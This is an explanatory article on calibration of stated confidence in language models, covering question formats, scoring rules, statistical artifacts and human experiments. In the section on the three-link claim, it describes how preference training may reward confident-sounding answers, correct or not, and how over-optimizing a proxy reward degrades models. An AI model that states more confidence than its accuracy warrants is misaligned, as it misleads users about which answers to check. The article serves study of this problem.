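# How the form of a probability question affects the confidence that language models state and that training rewards

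## How a model's confidence is asked for and judged

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. People who use one to look up facts can also ask for the probability that its answer is correct, and a good probability tells them which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one of them gives lower confidence to its errors, only its users can use the stated confidence to find them. The question that asks for a probability can take several forms, and researchers want to know whether the form alone raises or lowers the number the model gives. They also want to know whether the later stages of training, which reward the responses that people or other models prefer, turn such a shift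 into lasting overconfidence.

### One question in four forms

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of experiments with people, illustrates different ways of asking for a probability with the question "What is absinthe?" An experimenter can offer two options, a precious stone or a liqueur, and ask the respondent to pick the likelier one and then give the probability, from 50% to 100%, that the pick is right. This is called a half-range question, and it is an example of the choice-then-confidence format, in which the respondent answers first and then gives a probability for that answer. The scale starts at 50% because a respondent who thinks an option is less likely than that should pick the other one. With k options, the lowest sensible report is 1/k, which is the accuracy of pure guessing and is called the chance floor. For four options, it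 is 25%.

In a full-range question, the experimenter presents a statement, such as "Absinthe is a precious stone", and the respondent gives the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it is true, without first choosing an answer. In a third form, the respondent divides 100% among all the listed options. In the fourth, there are no listed options, so the respondent writes an answer and gives a number for their confidence in it.

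The same beliefs can lead to different replies depending on the form of the question. Suppose a person gives a 60% probability that absinthe is a liqueur, 20% that it is a precious stone and 20% that it is a Caribbean island. Asked an open question, they answer "a liqueur, 60%". Asked how likely it is that absinthe is a precious stone, they answer 20%. Given all three options, they answer 60%, 20% and 20%. If the question offers only the stone and the liqueur, and they trust that one of them is right, they rule out the island, and their half-range reply is "liqueur, 75%", because 60/80 is 75%.

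That works only if the respondent is coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the rules of probability however the question is asked. Suppose someone picks the liqueur at 75% and later, rating the two statements separately, gives the liqueur 75% and the stone 45%. The separate ratings add up to 120%, although exactly one of the statements is right, and no calculation will convert one reply into the other. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, calls coherence "internal consistency" and distinguishes it from external correspondence, the match between probabilities and what turns out to be true. A respondent can be fully coherent and know nothing about the subject.

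A format artifact is a pattern in reported confidence that comes from the way of asking and not from what the respondent knows. Suppose that two forms of a question draw the same answers from a model but different average confidence. Accuracy is then the same under both, so at most one of the two averages can match it. (Arithmetic alone can produce misleading patterns of this kind, even in the replies of an unbiased judge.)

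Prompts for language models follow the same forms, with a few additions. The simplest prompt in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) asks for an answer and the confidence in it, which is choice-then-confidence with free answers. Another prompt in that paper opens a fresh chat, shows a possible answer and asks how likely it is to be correct, which is close to a full-range question. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) asked for several guesses with a probability for each, either all in one reply or with the probabilities in a second round. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) has the model write out a whole probability distribution. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that timing also matters, because a model that states its confidence before reasoning can base it only on the question, not on the reasoning.

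### What counts as the model's confidence

Stated confidence is the probability or confidence label that a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Papers often call it "verbalized confidence", though Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) used "verbalized probability" in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. When the model writes a label such as "highly likely", researchers must convert it to a number. Tian and colleagues based one set of conversions on a survey of 123 people. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, instead spaced seven labels evenly from 0 to 1. This turns "very high" into 100%, so a wrong answer with that label counts as the largest possible error.

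Token-probability confidence needs no question about confidence at all. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product over its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Lin and colleagues point out that this measure depends on an answer's wording as well as its claim. A model certain that the first US president was Washington may still divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by labelling the options with letters and measuring the probability of each letter.

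The same paper introduced P(True). Researchers give the model a question, a proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True". They read this from the token probabilities, but the question resembles a full-range one because it specifies the answer in advance. If a company keeps token probabilities private, researchers can estimate P(True) by asking repeatedly and counting how often the model answers "True". Tian and colleagues used ten samples per question.

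Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against treating these measures as substitutes, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. Users see only the text. A claim that stated confidence is inflated therefore needs evidence about stated confidence, and results on token probabilities are only indirect evidence for it.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so one wrong answer at 70% confidence does not show that a model is miscalibrated. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds the proportion of correct answers. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the average confidence.

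Suppose a model gives ten answers, stating 90% confidence in five of them and 60% in the other five. Four of the first five and two of the second five are correct, so its accuracy is 60%. Its average confidence is 75%, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

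ECE = 5/10 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 5/10 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

Here ECE equals overconfidence because confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins. If four of the second five answers were correct, that bin would be underconfident by 20 points. Average confidence would then be 5 points below accuracy, but ECE would still be 0.15 because it measures the size of each gap and ignores its direction.

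The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, so lower is better. Each of the four correct answers at 90% adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81. Each of the two correct answers at 60% adds 0.16 and each of the three wrong ones adds 0.36. The total is 0.04 + 0.81 + 0.32 + 1.08 = 2.25, which divided by ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the reported probability equals the reporter's actual belief. If the belief is q and the report is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q.

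The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A coin flip would score 0.5. For example, six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. If the correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the lower in 2, and the same in 10, and ties count as half a win, AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

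Now keep the ten answers and change only the numbers attached to them.

| Stated confidence | Average | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for the first five, 60% for the rest | 75% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% for the first five, 40% for the rest | 60% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The respondent in the second row always states the base rate, which is the overall share of correct answers. Its calibration is perfect, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Yates shows that the base rate a is the best constant to report, because always reporting c gives a Brier score of a(1 − a) + (c − a)², which is lowest when c = a. Meteorologists called such forecasters "no skill". Yates considered this a little unfair, because stating the base rate can itself require considerable knowledge.

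The overconfident first row gets a better Brier score than this respondent. A partition that Lichtenstein and colleagues take from the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows why. The score equals the variance of the outcomes (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), plus a penalty for miscalibration (0.025 in the first row), minus a credit for sorting answers into groups with different accuracy (0.04 in the first row). The third row has the same sorting without the miscalibration. AUROC is the same in the first and third rows because the order of the answers does not change. So if a question format added ten points to every reported confidence, the shift could change ECE and overconfidence but not AUROC.

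Comparing ECE figures within one study is much safer than comparing them between studies, which can calculate ECE differently. Kadavath and colleagues used only the model's confidence in its top option and grouped predictions into ten bins of equal size. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used its confidence in all four options of each question, three of which are always wrong, and grouped predictions into bins of equal width.

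### From base model to assistant

A base model is the product of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. To get a confidence report from such a model, researchers write the question as an unfinished text for the model to complete.

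Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training on instructions paired with good responses, so that the model learns to reply. It also teaches the model the chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's. Early recipes used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, mostly synthetic.

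A reward model is trained on preferences to score responses. People, or other language models, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then take a language model, usually one that has already been fine-tuned, modify it to output a single number, and train it to score the preferred response above the rejected one. Raters may check whether an answer is true, but the method does not require them to.

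In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm has commonly been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small, and developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the sequence of fine-tuning, reward model and PPO that later work treats as standard. Lambert stresses that the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, so optimizing hard for it can make a model worse.

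Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons as RLHF but doesn't train a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. RLHF and DPO together make up preference training, which by 2026 is one part of a longer process. Leading models go through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code runs. A comparison between a base model and the released assistant therefore reflects the combined effect of all these stages.

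### The claim and its three links

The claim under test has three steps: the format of a question distorts the confidence that a model states, the reward favours the distorted report, and training then spreads the distortion, so that the model states too much confidence in general. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe the last two steps as one mechanism, in which a reward model that favours confident responses, correct or not, trains an overconfident model. Tian and colleagues describe a different mechanism, in which reinforcement learning encourages a model to concentrate probability on the most preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer is right. This could inflate token probabilities even if the question's format had no effect, so a rise in confidence after training does not by itself show that the claim is true.

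To test the first link, researchers would put the same questions to the same model in two formats. The results would support the link only if stated confidence differed by more than coherent conversion allows, with the answers held fixed or the change in accuracy taken into account. If the replies convert as the coherent respondent's did on the absinthe question, there is no distortion for training to reward.

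The test for the second link is to change only the confidence that a response states and see which version the reward model or human rater prefers. A preference for high confidence on correct answers alone would be harmless, and even useful. The link holds only if the preference persists on wrong answers or is stronger than the answers' accuracy warrants. The favoured reports must also be the ones that the format distorts, so a general preference for confident prose is not enough.

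Testing the third link requires measuring one model's confidence immediately before and after preference training, both in the format that the training used and in others. A better experiment would be to train copies of one model on the same prompts and vary only how the reward treats confidence. If the copies end up equally overconfident, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in supervised fine-tuning or the chat template.

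## What arithmetic predicts before any experiment

The first part of the claim, that a question's format distorts stated confidence, can look true for reasons unrelated to how a person or a model judges evidence. Some formats set a minimum for the answer, and some keep only the larger of two numbers. Either feature can make average confidence differ from accuracy, even if the judge does not lean toward certainty. Researchers who can calculate that difference can subtract it before concluding that there is a bias.

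### The chance floor

Suppose a judge gives k options the probabilities p₁, …, p_k and is sure that exactly one option is right, so the probabilities sum to 1. They cannot all be below 1/k, because their sum would then be below k × 1/k = 1. The largest is therefore at least 1/k, and it equals 1/k only when all the options are equally likely. A coherent judge who picks the most likely option therefore reports a probability of at least 1/k, the chance floor. The argument fails if the judge suspects that the right answer is missing from the list. With four options, such a judge can coherently give the best one 15%, which is below the floor of 25%.

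The floor restricts confidence but not accuracy. Average confidence lies between 1/k and 1, so at accuracy a, overconfidence lies between 1/k − a and 1 − a. A judge who gets 80% of two-option questions right can be overconfident by at most 20 points and underconfident by at most 30. With four options, underconfidence at the same accuracy can reach 55 points. Trick questions can push accuracy below chance, where even the most cautious coherent judge looks overconfident. For example, someone who gets 15% of four-option questions right is overconfident by at least 10 points. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that with two options, a judge can't be underconfident at 50% correct or less, or overconfident at 100% correct.

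### How choosing an answer raises confidence

A judge who knows nothing about a set of two-option questions might report 0.3 or 0.7 at random when asked for the probability that option A is right. Option A is right half the time and the reports average 0.5, so this full-range question shows no gap between average confidence and accuracy. Suppose the judge instead chooses an option first and then states its confidence in that choice. When its number for A is 0.7, it picks A with 70% confidence, and when the number is 0.3, it picks B with 70% confidence. The judge is now overconfident by 20 points, because it always reports 70% but is right half the time.

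The judge's beliefs are the same in both formats. If p is the probability for A, the choice-then-confidence reply is 0.5 + |p − 0.5|, which folds the lower half of the scale onto the upper half. On the full scale, a report that is 0.2 too high cancels one that is 0.2 too low in the average gap. After folding, both count as overconfidence. The judge is miscalibrated in both formats, because A is right half the time whether the judge gives it 70% or 30%. Both formats give an ECE of 0.2 and a Brier score of 0.29, and only the average gap differs.

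Folding, which restates a probability of 0.3 for answer A as 0.7 for the alternative, does not make a calibrated judge overconfident. If A were right 70% of the time when given 0.7 and 30% of the time when given 0.3, the folded answers would also be right 70% of the time. So a model whose stated probabilities average 50% on full-range questions and 70% after it chooses an answer may simply be reporting the same beliefs in both forms.

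Overconfidence appears in different places on the two scales. In *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) explain that on the full scale, statements to which an overconfident judge gives a probability above 50% are true less often than the judge's probabilities imply, while those given a probability below 50% are true more often. If statements are true less often than implied along the whole scale, the judge tends to call things true. The researchers regard this tendency as a separate bias, and it is mostly what the average gap between stated probability and the share of true statements measures on the full scale.

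In the 0.3-or-0.7 example, the errors mirror each other: whatever A gains, B loses. Independent errors also inflate confidence. Suppose that k options are equally likely, so any choice is right with probability 1/k. The judge estimates each option separately, and each estimate is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal chance. The judge then picks the option with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random, and reports that estimate. It is too high unless all k estimates are too low, which has probability 1/2^k, so the average inflation is

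0.1 × (1 − 1/2^k) − 0.1 × 1/2^k = 0.1 × (1 − 2/2^k)

With two options, the judge reports 60% three times in four and 40% otherwise, which averages 55%, or 5 points too high. With four options, the judge reports 35% fifteen times in sixteen and 15% otherwise, which averages 33.75%, or 8.75 points too high. Each estimate is correct on average, but the judge reports the highest one, which is more likely to be an overestimate.

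This effect depends on the options being close. If the true probabilities are 90% and 10%, an error of 10 percentage points never changes the choice, and the errors in the reported number average out to zero. The errors must also differ between options, since an error shared by all of them doesn't change which has the highest estimate. The calculation keeps the error at 10 percentage points however many options there are, which becomes implausible for long lists, because with ten equally likely options every estimate would be 0% or 20%.

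Separate estimates need not sum to 100%. With two options, they sum to 120%, 100% or 80%. Researchers can normalise them by dividing each estimate by the sum, but this does not remove the inflation. With two options, the highest estimate still averages 55%, because two equal estimates become 50% each, and 60% and 40% stay as they are. With four options, the inflation rises from 8.75 points to about 9.5, mainly because one estimate of 35% beside three of 15% becomes 35/80, or almost 44%. Normalising does enforce the floor, so four estimates of 15% become four of 25%. The floor also applies to token probabilities rescaled to sum to 100% over the option letters, but picking the top letter can still inflate confidence.

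### Why hard questions produce overconfidence and easy ones underconfidence

Picking the highest estimate inflates confidence most on hard questions, because near-ties are common there. This contributes to the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. In experiments with two options, overconfidence changes to underconfidence at about 75% correct. Some psychologists have explained the effect by the way people weigh evidence, but random error can produce it too.

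Random reporting errors can make a calibrated judge look miscalibrated near the ends of a scale. Suppose a judge's beliefs are calibrated, but each report is randomly 10 points too high or too low, and any report outside the 50–100% scale moves to the nearest end. A belief of 50% is reported as 50% or 60%, which averages 55%. A belief of 100% is reported as 90% or 100%, which averages 95%. Reports of a 75% belief average 75%. The judge looks 5 points overconfident when guessing and 5 points underconfident when certain.

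Juslin and colleagues also consider a respondent whose confidence is unrelated to the questions and spread evenly over the half-range scale, from 50% to 100%. This respondent's confidence averages 75% on every test, so overconfidence falls by one point for each extra point of accuracy and reaches zero at 75% correct. The average would be 62.5% with four options and a scale starting at 25%, and 50% with a scale starting at 0%. At 70% accuracy, the respondent would look 5 points overconfident with two options, 7.5 points underconfident with four, and 20 points underconfident on the scale starting at 0%.

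Random error also makes the result depend on how researchers group people's estimates. Some studies average the estimates at each objective probability and mostly find underconfidence. Others calculate accuracy at each level of stated confidence and mostly find overconfidence. *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that the same data can produce both results if each estimate is a true judgment plus random error.

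For example, suppose a judge has a calibrated belief of 60% on half of the questions and 80% on the rest, again with slips of 10 points. The reports are 50%, 70% and 90%. Reports of 90% all come from beliefs of 80%, so 80% of those answers are right. Reports of 50% all come from beliefs of 60%, so 60% of those are right. The judge seems overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, and ECE is 0.05, although average confidence and accuracy are both 70%.

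Ferrell (1995), in *A model for realism of confidence judgments*, explains the hard-easy effect without assuming any errors in reporting. In his partition model, each of two options produces an internal signal, and the judge picks the option with the stronger one. The right option's signal minus the wrong one's follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of this distribution determines how often the judge is right. The judge knows only the size of the difference and converts it to a stated confidence using fixed cutoffs. In Ferrell's example, a difference below 0.35 becomes 50%, one from 0.35 to 0.57 becomes 60%, one from 0.57 to 0.74 becomes 70%, and so on up to 100% for anything above 1.2.

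If the judge is right 75% of the time, the mean of Z is 0.675. The judge gives a correct answer at 70% confidence when Z lies between 0.57 and 0.74, which has probability 0.0677, and a wrong answer at 70% confidence when Z lies between −0.74 and −0.57, which has probability 0.0280. So the judge is right on 0.0677/(0.0677 + 0.0280), or about 71%, of the answers given at 70%, which is almost perfect calibration. If the cutoffs stay the same, this figure falls to 58% on a harder test with 60% accuracy and rises to 84% on an easier one with 90% accuracy. A judge who gets no feedback may be unable to tell that the cutoffs should move.

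Ferrell fitted the model to an experiment by Keren, in which people saw a ring for a moment and judged which side had a gap. Small and large gaps came in random order, so nobody could prepare separate cutoffs for them. People judged 67% of the small gaps and 79% of the large ones correctly, and their calibration shifted toward overconfidence on the small ones. The fitted cutoffs for the two sizes did not differ significantly. Ferrell also fitted cutoffs to a random set of questions about countries. With those cutoffs and only the accuracy changed, the model predicted calibration on a harder, hand-picked set quite well.

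Correct reasoning can also lead to the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, consider someone who has just taken a quiz and has only a rough impression of the score. By Bayes's rule, the best estimate lies between the score they expected beforehand and this impression:

estimate = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose w is 0.4 and everyone expected 5 out of 10. If impressions are right on average, people who scored 2 will estimate 3.2 on average, and people who scored 9 will estimate 7.4. The first group overestimates and the second underestimates, even though nobody reasoned incorrectly.

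So many kinds of judge show the hard-easy effect that it is weak evidence for any one explanation. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proves this with a short calculation. Let a be the accuracy on a test and f the average confidence. The covariance between accuracy and overconfidence across tests is

cov(a, f − a) = cov(a, f) − var(a)

A negative value means a hard-easy effect. For a student who rushes through the tests without reading the questions, cov(a, f) is zero, so the effect must appear if accuracy varies. It also appears for a judge who is perfectly calibrated on every question, because luck changes the number of correct answers but not the judge's confidence. In Merkle's model, when beliefs are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, random reporting error would remove the effect only if the error's variance were at least 0.167, but estimates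 from real experiments are between 0.015 and 0.03. The result is the same for full-range questions.

Merkle assumes that all the tests draw on the same mix of questions and differ in difficulty only by luck. That is reasonable for short tests. At 75% accuracy, luck moves the score by about 6 percentage points (one standard error) on a 50-question test, but by only about 1.4 on a 1,000-question test. A large hard-easy effect across big benchmarks (the standard question sets for testing language models) therefore needs another explanation, such as the limits of the confidence scale or confidence that barely responds to difficulty.

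### The case that a real bias remains

Juslin and colleagues tried to measure how much of the effect remains in people. They collected results from 130 groups of participants who had answered two-option general knowledge questions. Experimenters had picked the questions for 95 groups and drawn them at random from a defined set, such as all pairs of countries, for the other 35. Hand-picked questions can include too many with surprising answers, such as that Rome is further north than New York. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the hand-picked questions and 72% on the random ones. Overconfidence was therefore 9 points on the hand-picked questions and about 1 point on the random ones.

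They then corrected 17 of their own random-question samples for two statistical effects. Before correction, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy. Removing the estimated effect of the scale's ends reduced this to 0.41. Accuracy is also part of the overconfidence score, so an unlucky sample looks both harder and more overconfident. To remove that overlap, they measured difficulty on half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half. This correction alone reduced the fall from 0.63 to 0.42 points. With both corrections it was 0.20, which was not statistically significant. They warn that errors can accumulate when corrections are combined like this.

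Brenner, Koehler and colleagues had argued earlier, in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996), that a real bias exists. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a different picture from plotting confidence against accuracy, but average confidence minus overall accuracy is the same either way. They cite a study in which Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of US states at random and asked people which had the larger population. People were 75% confident and 68% accurate. In their own experiment, 39 students read personality profiles and predicted how people with those profiles had answered a questionnaire. The students were 72.1% confident and 59.6% accurate.

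The ends of the scale explain only part of these gaps. By Juslin and colleagues' estimate of the error, the ends should add about 2 points of overconfidence at 68% accuracy and about 4 points at 60%, while the observed gaps were 7 and 12.5 points. These figures are rough because the estimate comes from different people and questions. Random error in the beliefs themselves, before the choice, could add much more, as it did for the judge who knew nothing. But in that case people really would hold stronger beliefs than their knowledge justifies, and anyone relying on those beliefs would suffer as they would from any other bias.

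Juslin and colleagues set a strict test, under which a bias in how people process information should appear at most levels of accuracy, including those above 75%. They found no study with randomly selected questions and accuracy above 75% that showed significant overconfidence. This counts against a constant upward shift in confidence. But a bias that is strong only on hard questions would also fail the test, and in their review, people were still 5 points overconfident on sets of randomly selected questions with accuracy below 70%.

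Moore and Healy describe a more persistent error called overprecision, which is too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain a number, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain it less than half the time. Changing the question makes this error larger or smaller but does not turn it into underprecision. Moore and Healy add that researchers cannot use confidence in a single answer to distinguish overprecision from overestimating one's performance, because being too sure of an answer is both.

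Repeating a question can separate random error from bias. Ariely and colleagues explain that the average of one judge's repeated estimates approaches that judge's expected report, so random scatter disappears. Errors caused by the ends of the scale remain because they do not cancel out. People may remember their earlier estimates, but researchers can ask a language model the same question about the same answer in a hundred separate chats.

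### Scoring the top answer or every option

Researchers also have to decide which probabilities to score. Top-class ECE uses only the highest probability for each question, and *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) describes it as perhaps the most reported version for more than two options. Nixon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that it does not check the probabilities of the other options, which can matter in practice. In an example from *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), two image models have the same confidence that a picture contains no creature, but divide the rest differently between a person and an animal. A self-driving car might need to treat a person and an animal differently.

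Class-wise ECE covers every option. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines it as the average of the ECEs calculated by treating each option in turn as "yes" and all the others as "no". A simpler method puts the probabilities of all the options into one set of bins. Both methods can give a much smaller figure than top-answer ECE on the same replies.

Suppose a model always gives 70% to its preferred option out of four and 10% to each of the others. The preferred option is right 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. Top-answer ECE is |0.4 − 0.7| = 0.30. If all the options count, a quarter of the probabilities have an error of 0.30 and three quarters have an error of 0.10:

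ECE = 1/4 × 0.30 + 3/4 × 0.10 = 0.15

More generally, if the preferred option's probability is too high by g and the other k − 1 options share the shortfall equally, the top-answer figure is g and the all-option figure is 2g/k. The two figures are equal with two options, but the all-option figure is half the top-answer figure with four options and a fifth of it with ten. Identical replies could therefore look twice as badly calibrated under the top-answer scoring of Kadavath and colleagues as under the scoring of all four options by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

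If the probabilities sum to 1 and all k options are scored, the average also cannot show overconfidence. The mean probability is 1/k and exactly one option in k is right, so the mean probability equals the fraction of correct options whatever the model believes. This is why the ignorant judge's full-range reports averaged 0.5 and seemed to match the truth.

Top-answer ECE can hide errors too. Suppose a model answers a set of two-option questions, picking A on half and B on the other half, always with 70% confidence. It is right 50% of the time when it picks A and 90% when it picks B. Overall it is right 70% of the time, so top-answer ECE is zero, and so is the version that pools all the options. Class-wise ECE, which measures A and B separately, is 0.20. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), Gupta and Ramdas also proposed checking calibration separately for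 each answer that a model picks. In one bin of their data, the error was about 0.15 for one class and 0.045 for another.

The floor on coherent confidence, which is 1/k with k options, also limits the penalty for underconfidence. A correct answer at the floor adds (1 − 1/k)² to the Brier total, which is 0.25 with two options and 0.56 with four. On a scale that starts at zero, a correct answer can add 1. A wrong answer at 100% adds 1 in every format, so having fewer options reduces the worst penalty for underconfidence but not for overconfidence. Fewer options do reduce how overconfident a guessing model can be on average, because more of its guesses are correct. A model that guesses at random and always states 100% is overconfident by 50 percentage points with two options, 75 with four, and almost 100 on open questions.

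## What experiments with people found

Psychologists used half-range questions for decades before anyone tested language models with them. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) cites an early study in which people's average confidence was 72.4% and they answered 63.8% of the questions correctly.

Yates and colleagues put questions of this kind to people in three countries. Median overconfidence was about 7 points among 44 Americans, 8 points among 92 Japanese participants and 13 points among 62 Chinese participants. Overconfidence can therefore differ considerably between groups that answer in similar formats. The formats were not identical, because the Americans marked a point on a line and the Chinese participants picked one of six numbers.

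These experiments concern the first step of the claim, that the format of a question affects the confidence people state. They suggest which formats to compare in models and what results to expect, but they cannot show how a model will behave.

### Choosing an answer before judging it

People who have just picked an answer may recall what supports it and neglect what doesn't. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this idea on 73 volunteers in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). The volunteers first answered ten two-option questions in the usual half-range form. They then answered ten more, but before choosing each answer they had to write down every reason they could find for and against each option and rate the strength of each reason. Among the 68 people with usable answers, overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8.

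Lower confidence accounts for only about a third of that improvement. Average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%, while accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. The rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, but without it, overconfidence would still have been 6.8 percentage points.

In a second experiment, 200 new volunteers chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. For comparison, each group also answered 30 questions in the usual way.

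| Reasons written after choosing | Overconfidence on the usual questions | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting the choice | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One contradicting the choice | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, perhaps because people had already thought of one. Only writing a contradicting reason significantly improved calibration, which the researchers measured as the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. Average overconfidence fell by 2.2 points, but that change was not significant. People found contradicting reasons hard to produce, and the researchers excluded 11 participants who had written mostly supporting ones. The improvement in calibration was still significant with those 11 included.

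The reasons from the first experiment show a similar imbalance. Confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the rated strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but only −0.02 with the rated strength of the first reason against it.

Koriat and colleagues then asked 44 more people to write one reason for each option before choosing. This did not improve calibration, so the order of choosing and giving reasons seemed to matter little. The researchers add that a person could still choose silently before writing. In every version of the experiment, people chose an answer before they gave a probability, so the results cannot show whether choosing raised their confidence.

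Some people may also have taken the request for objections as a hint to lower their numbers, as Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) point out in *Categorical Confidence*. The same doubt would apply to a prompt that tells a model to list reasons why its answer might be wrong. If the prompt also reduces confidence on questions where the model is underconfident, it is lowering the numbers regardless of the evidence.

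To find out what choosing does, researchers need a group that does not choose. Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, had one. Their participants judged general-knowledge questions and the outcomes of basketball games. Chow (1999), in *The Effects of Choice and Ego-Involvement on Confidence Judgments*, describes the three methods that they compared with 128 students:

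- choose one of two options, then give a probability from 50% to 100% that it is correct;
- choose one of two options, then give a probability from 0% to 100%;
- make no choice, and give a probability from 0% to 100% that an option already circled on the page is correct.

The researchers told the third group that a coin toss had decided which option to circle. They then folded this group's replies onto the upper half of the scale to compare them with the other groups' replies.

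Ronis and Yates found that choosing an answer lowered confidence in it. They had expected the opposite, because they thought choosing would make the answer more attractive. Overconfidence was 16.5 points in the group that made no choice and 9.8 points in the group that chose and used the full scale, with the half-range group in between. The students who made no choice gave the circled option a higher probability than the choosers gave it, although they knew that the circle meant nothing. Ronis and Yates conclude that the circle raised confidence and overconfidence and harmed calibration.

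Some of the gap between 16.5 and 9.8 points may come from the scale. Folding gives the third group a floor of 50%, which people who chose an answer and then used the full scale did not have. The half-range group did have that floor, so it is the fairer comparison, and the gap between it and the third group was smaller. The two groups that chose differed only in where the scale began. Because of the chance floor, a coherent person should give the same average on both scales, but the average was higher on the scale that began at 50%. This predicts that a model will state higher confidence when the prompt offers a range from 50% to 100% than when it offers one from 0% to 100%.

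In *The effect of choosing on confidence in choice*, Sniezek, Paese and Switzer (1990) also expected choosing to raise confidence. According to Chow, they had 104 undergraduates choose an answer, rate an option the researchers had circled arbitrarily, or rate their chance of answering a question correctly without answering it. The students who chose were the least overconfident and the best calibrated, and those who saw a circled option were the most overconfident. Asking for the probability of being wrong instead of right made no difference. Researchers can also check this in a model by changing one word of the prompt.

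Two later experiments had conflicting results. Scherer and De La Castro (1998), whose work Chow also reviews, found that people who chose an option were more overconfident than people who rated a circled one. Chow's own experiment found the opposite, but only among participants who had been led to see the task as personally important. Three of the four experiments therefore found less overconfidence after choosing. None of them isolates the effect of choosing, because the circle also suggests an answer, which may lead people to look for evidence for that option and ignore the other.

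The same problem arises when a researcher shows a model a possible answer and asks how likely it is to be correct. If models respond as people did in these experiments, they will rate an answer more highly because the prompt has singled it out. Researchers can test for this by asking about each option in turn and adding up the ratings. If exactly one of two options is right, a total well above 100% would mean that singling out an answer raises its rating.

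People can also have high confidence in an option before they choose it. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, a paper with four studies of students and managers, starts from the fact that people are more likely to choose an option if they overestimate it. The same effect occurs when someone picks the highest of several noisy estimates, and it doesn't require an urge to justify the decision. To separate this from an effect of choosing, researchers can ask for a probability for every option, then a choice, then the probabilities again. Only a rise in the chosen option's probability would count as an effect of choosing.

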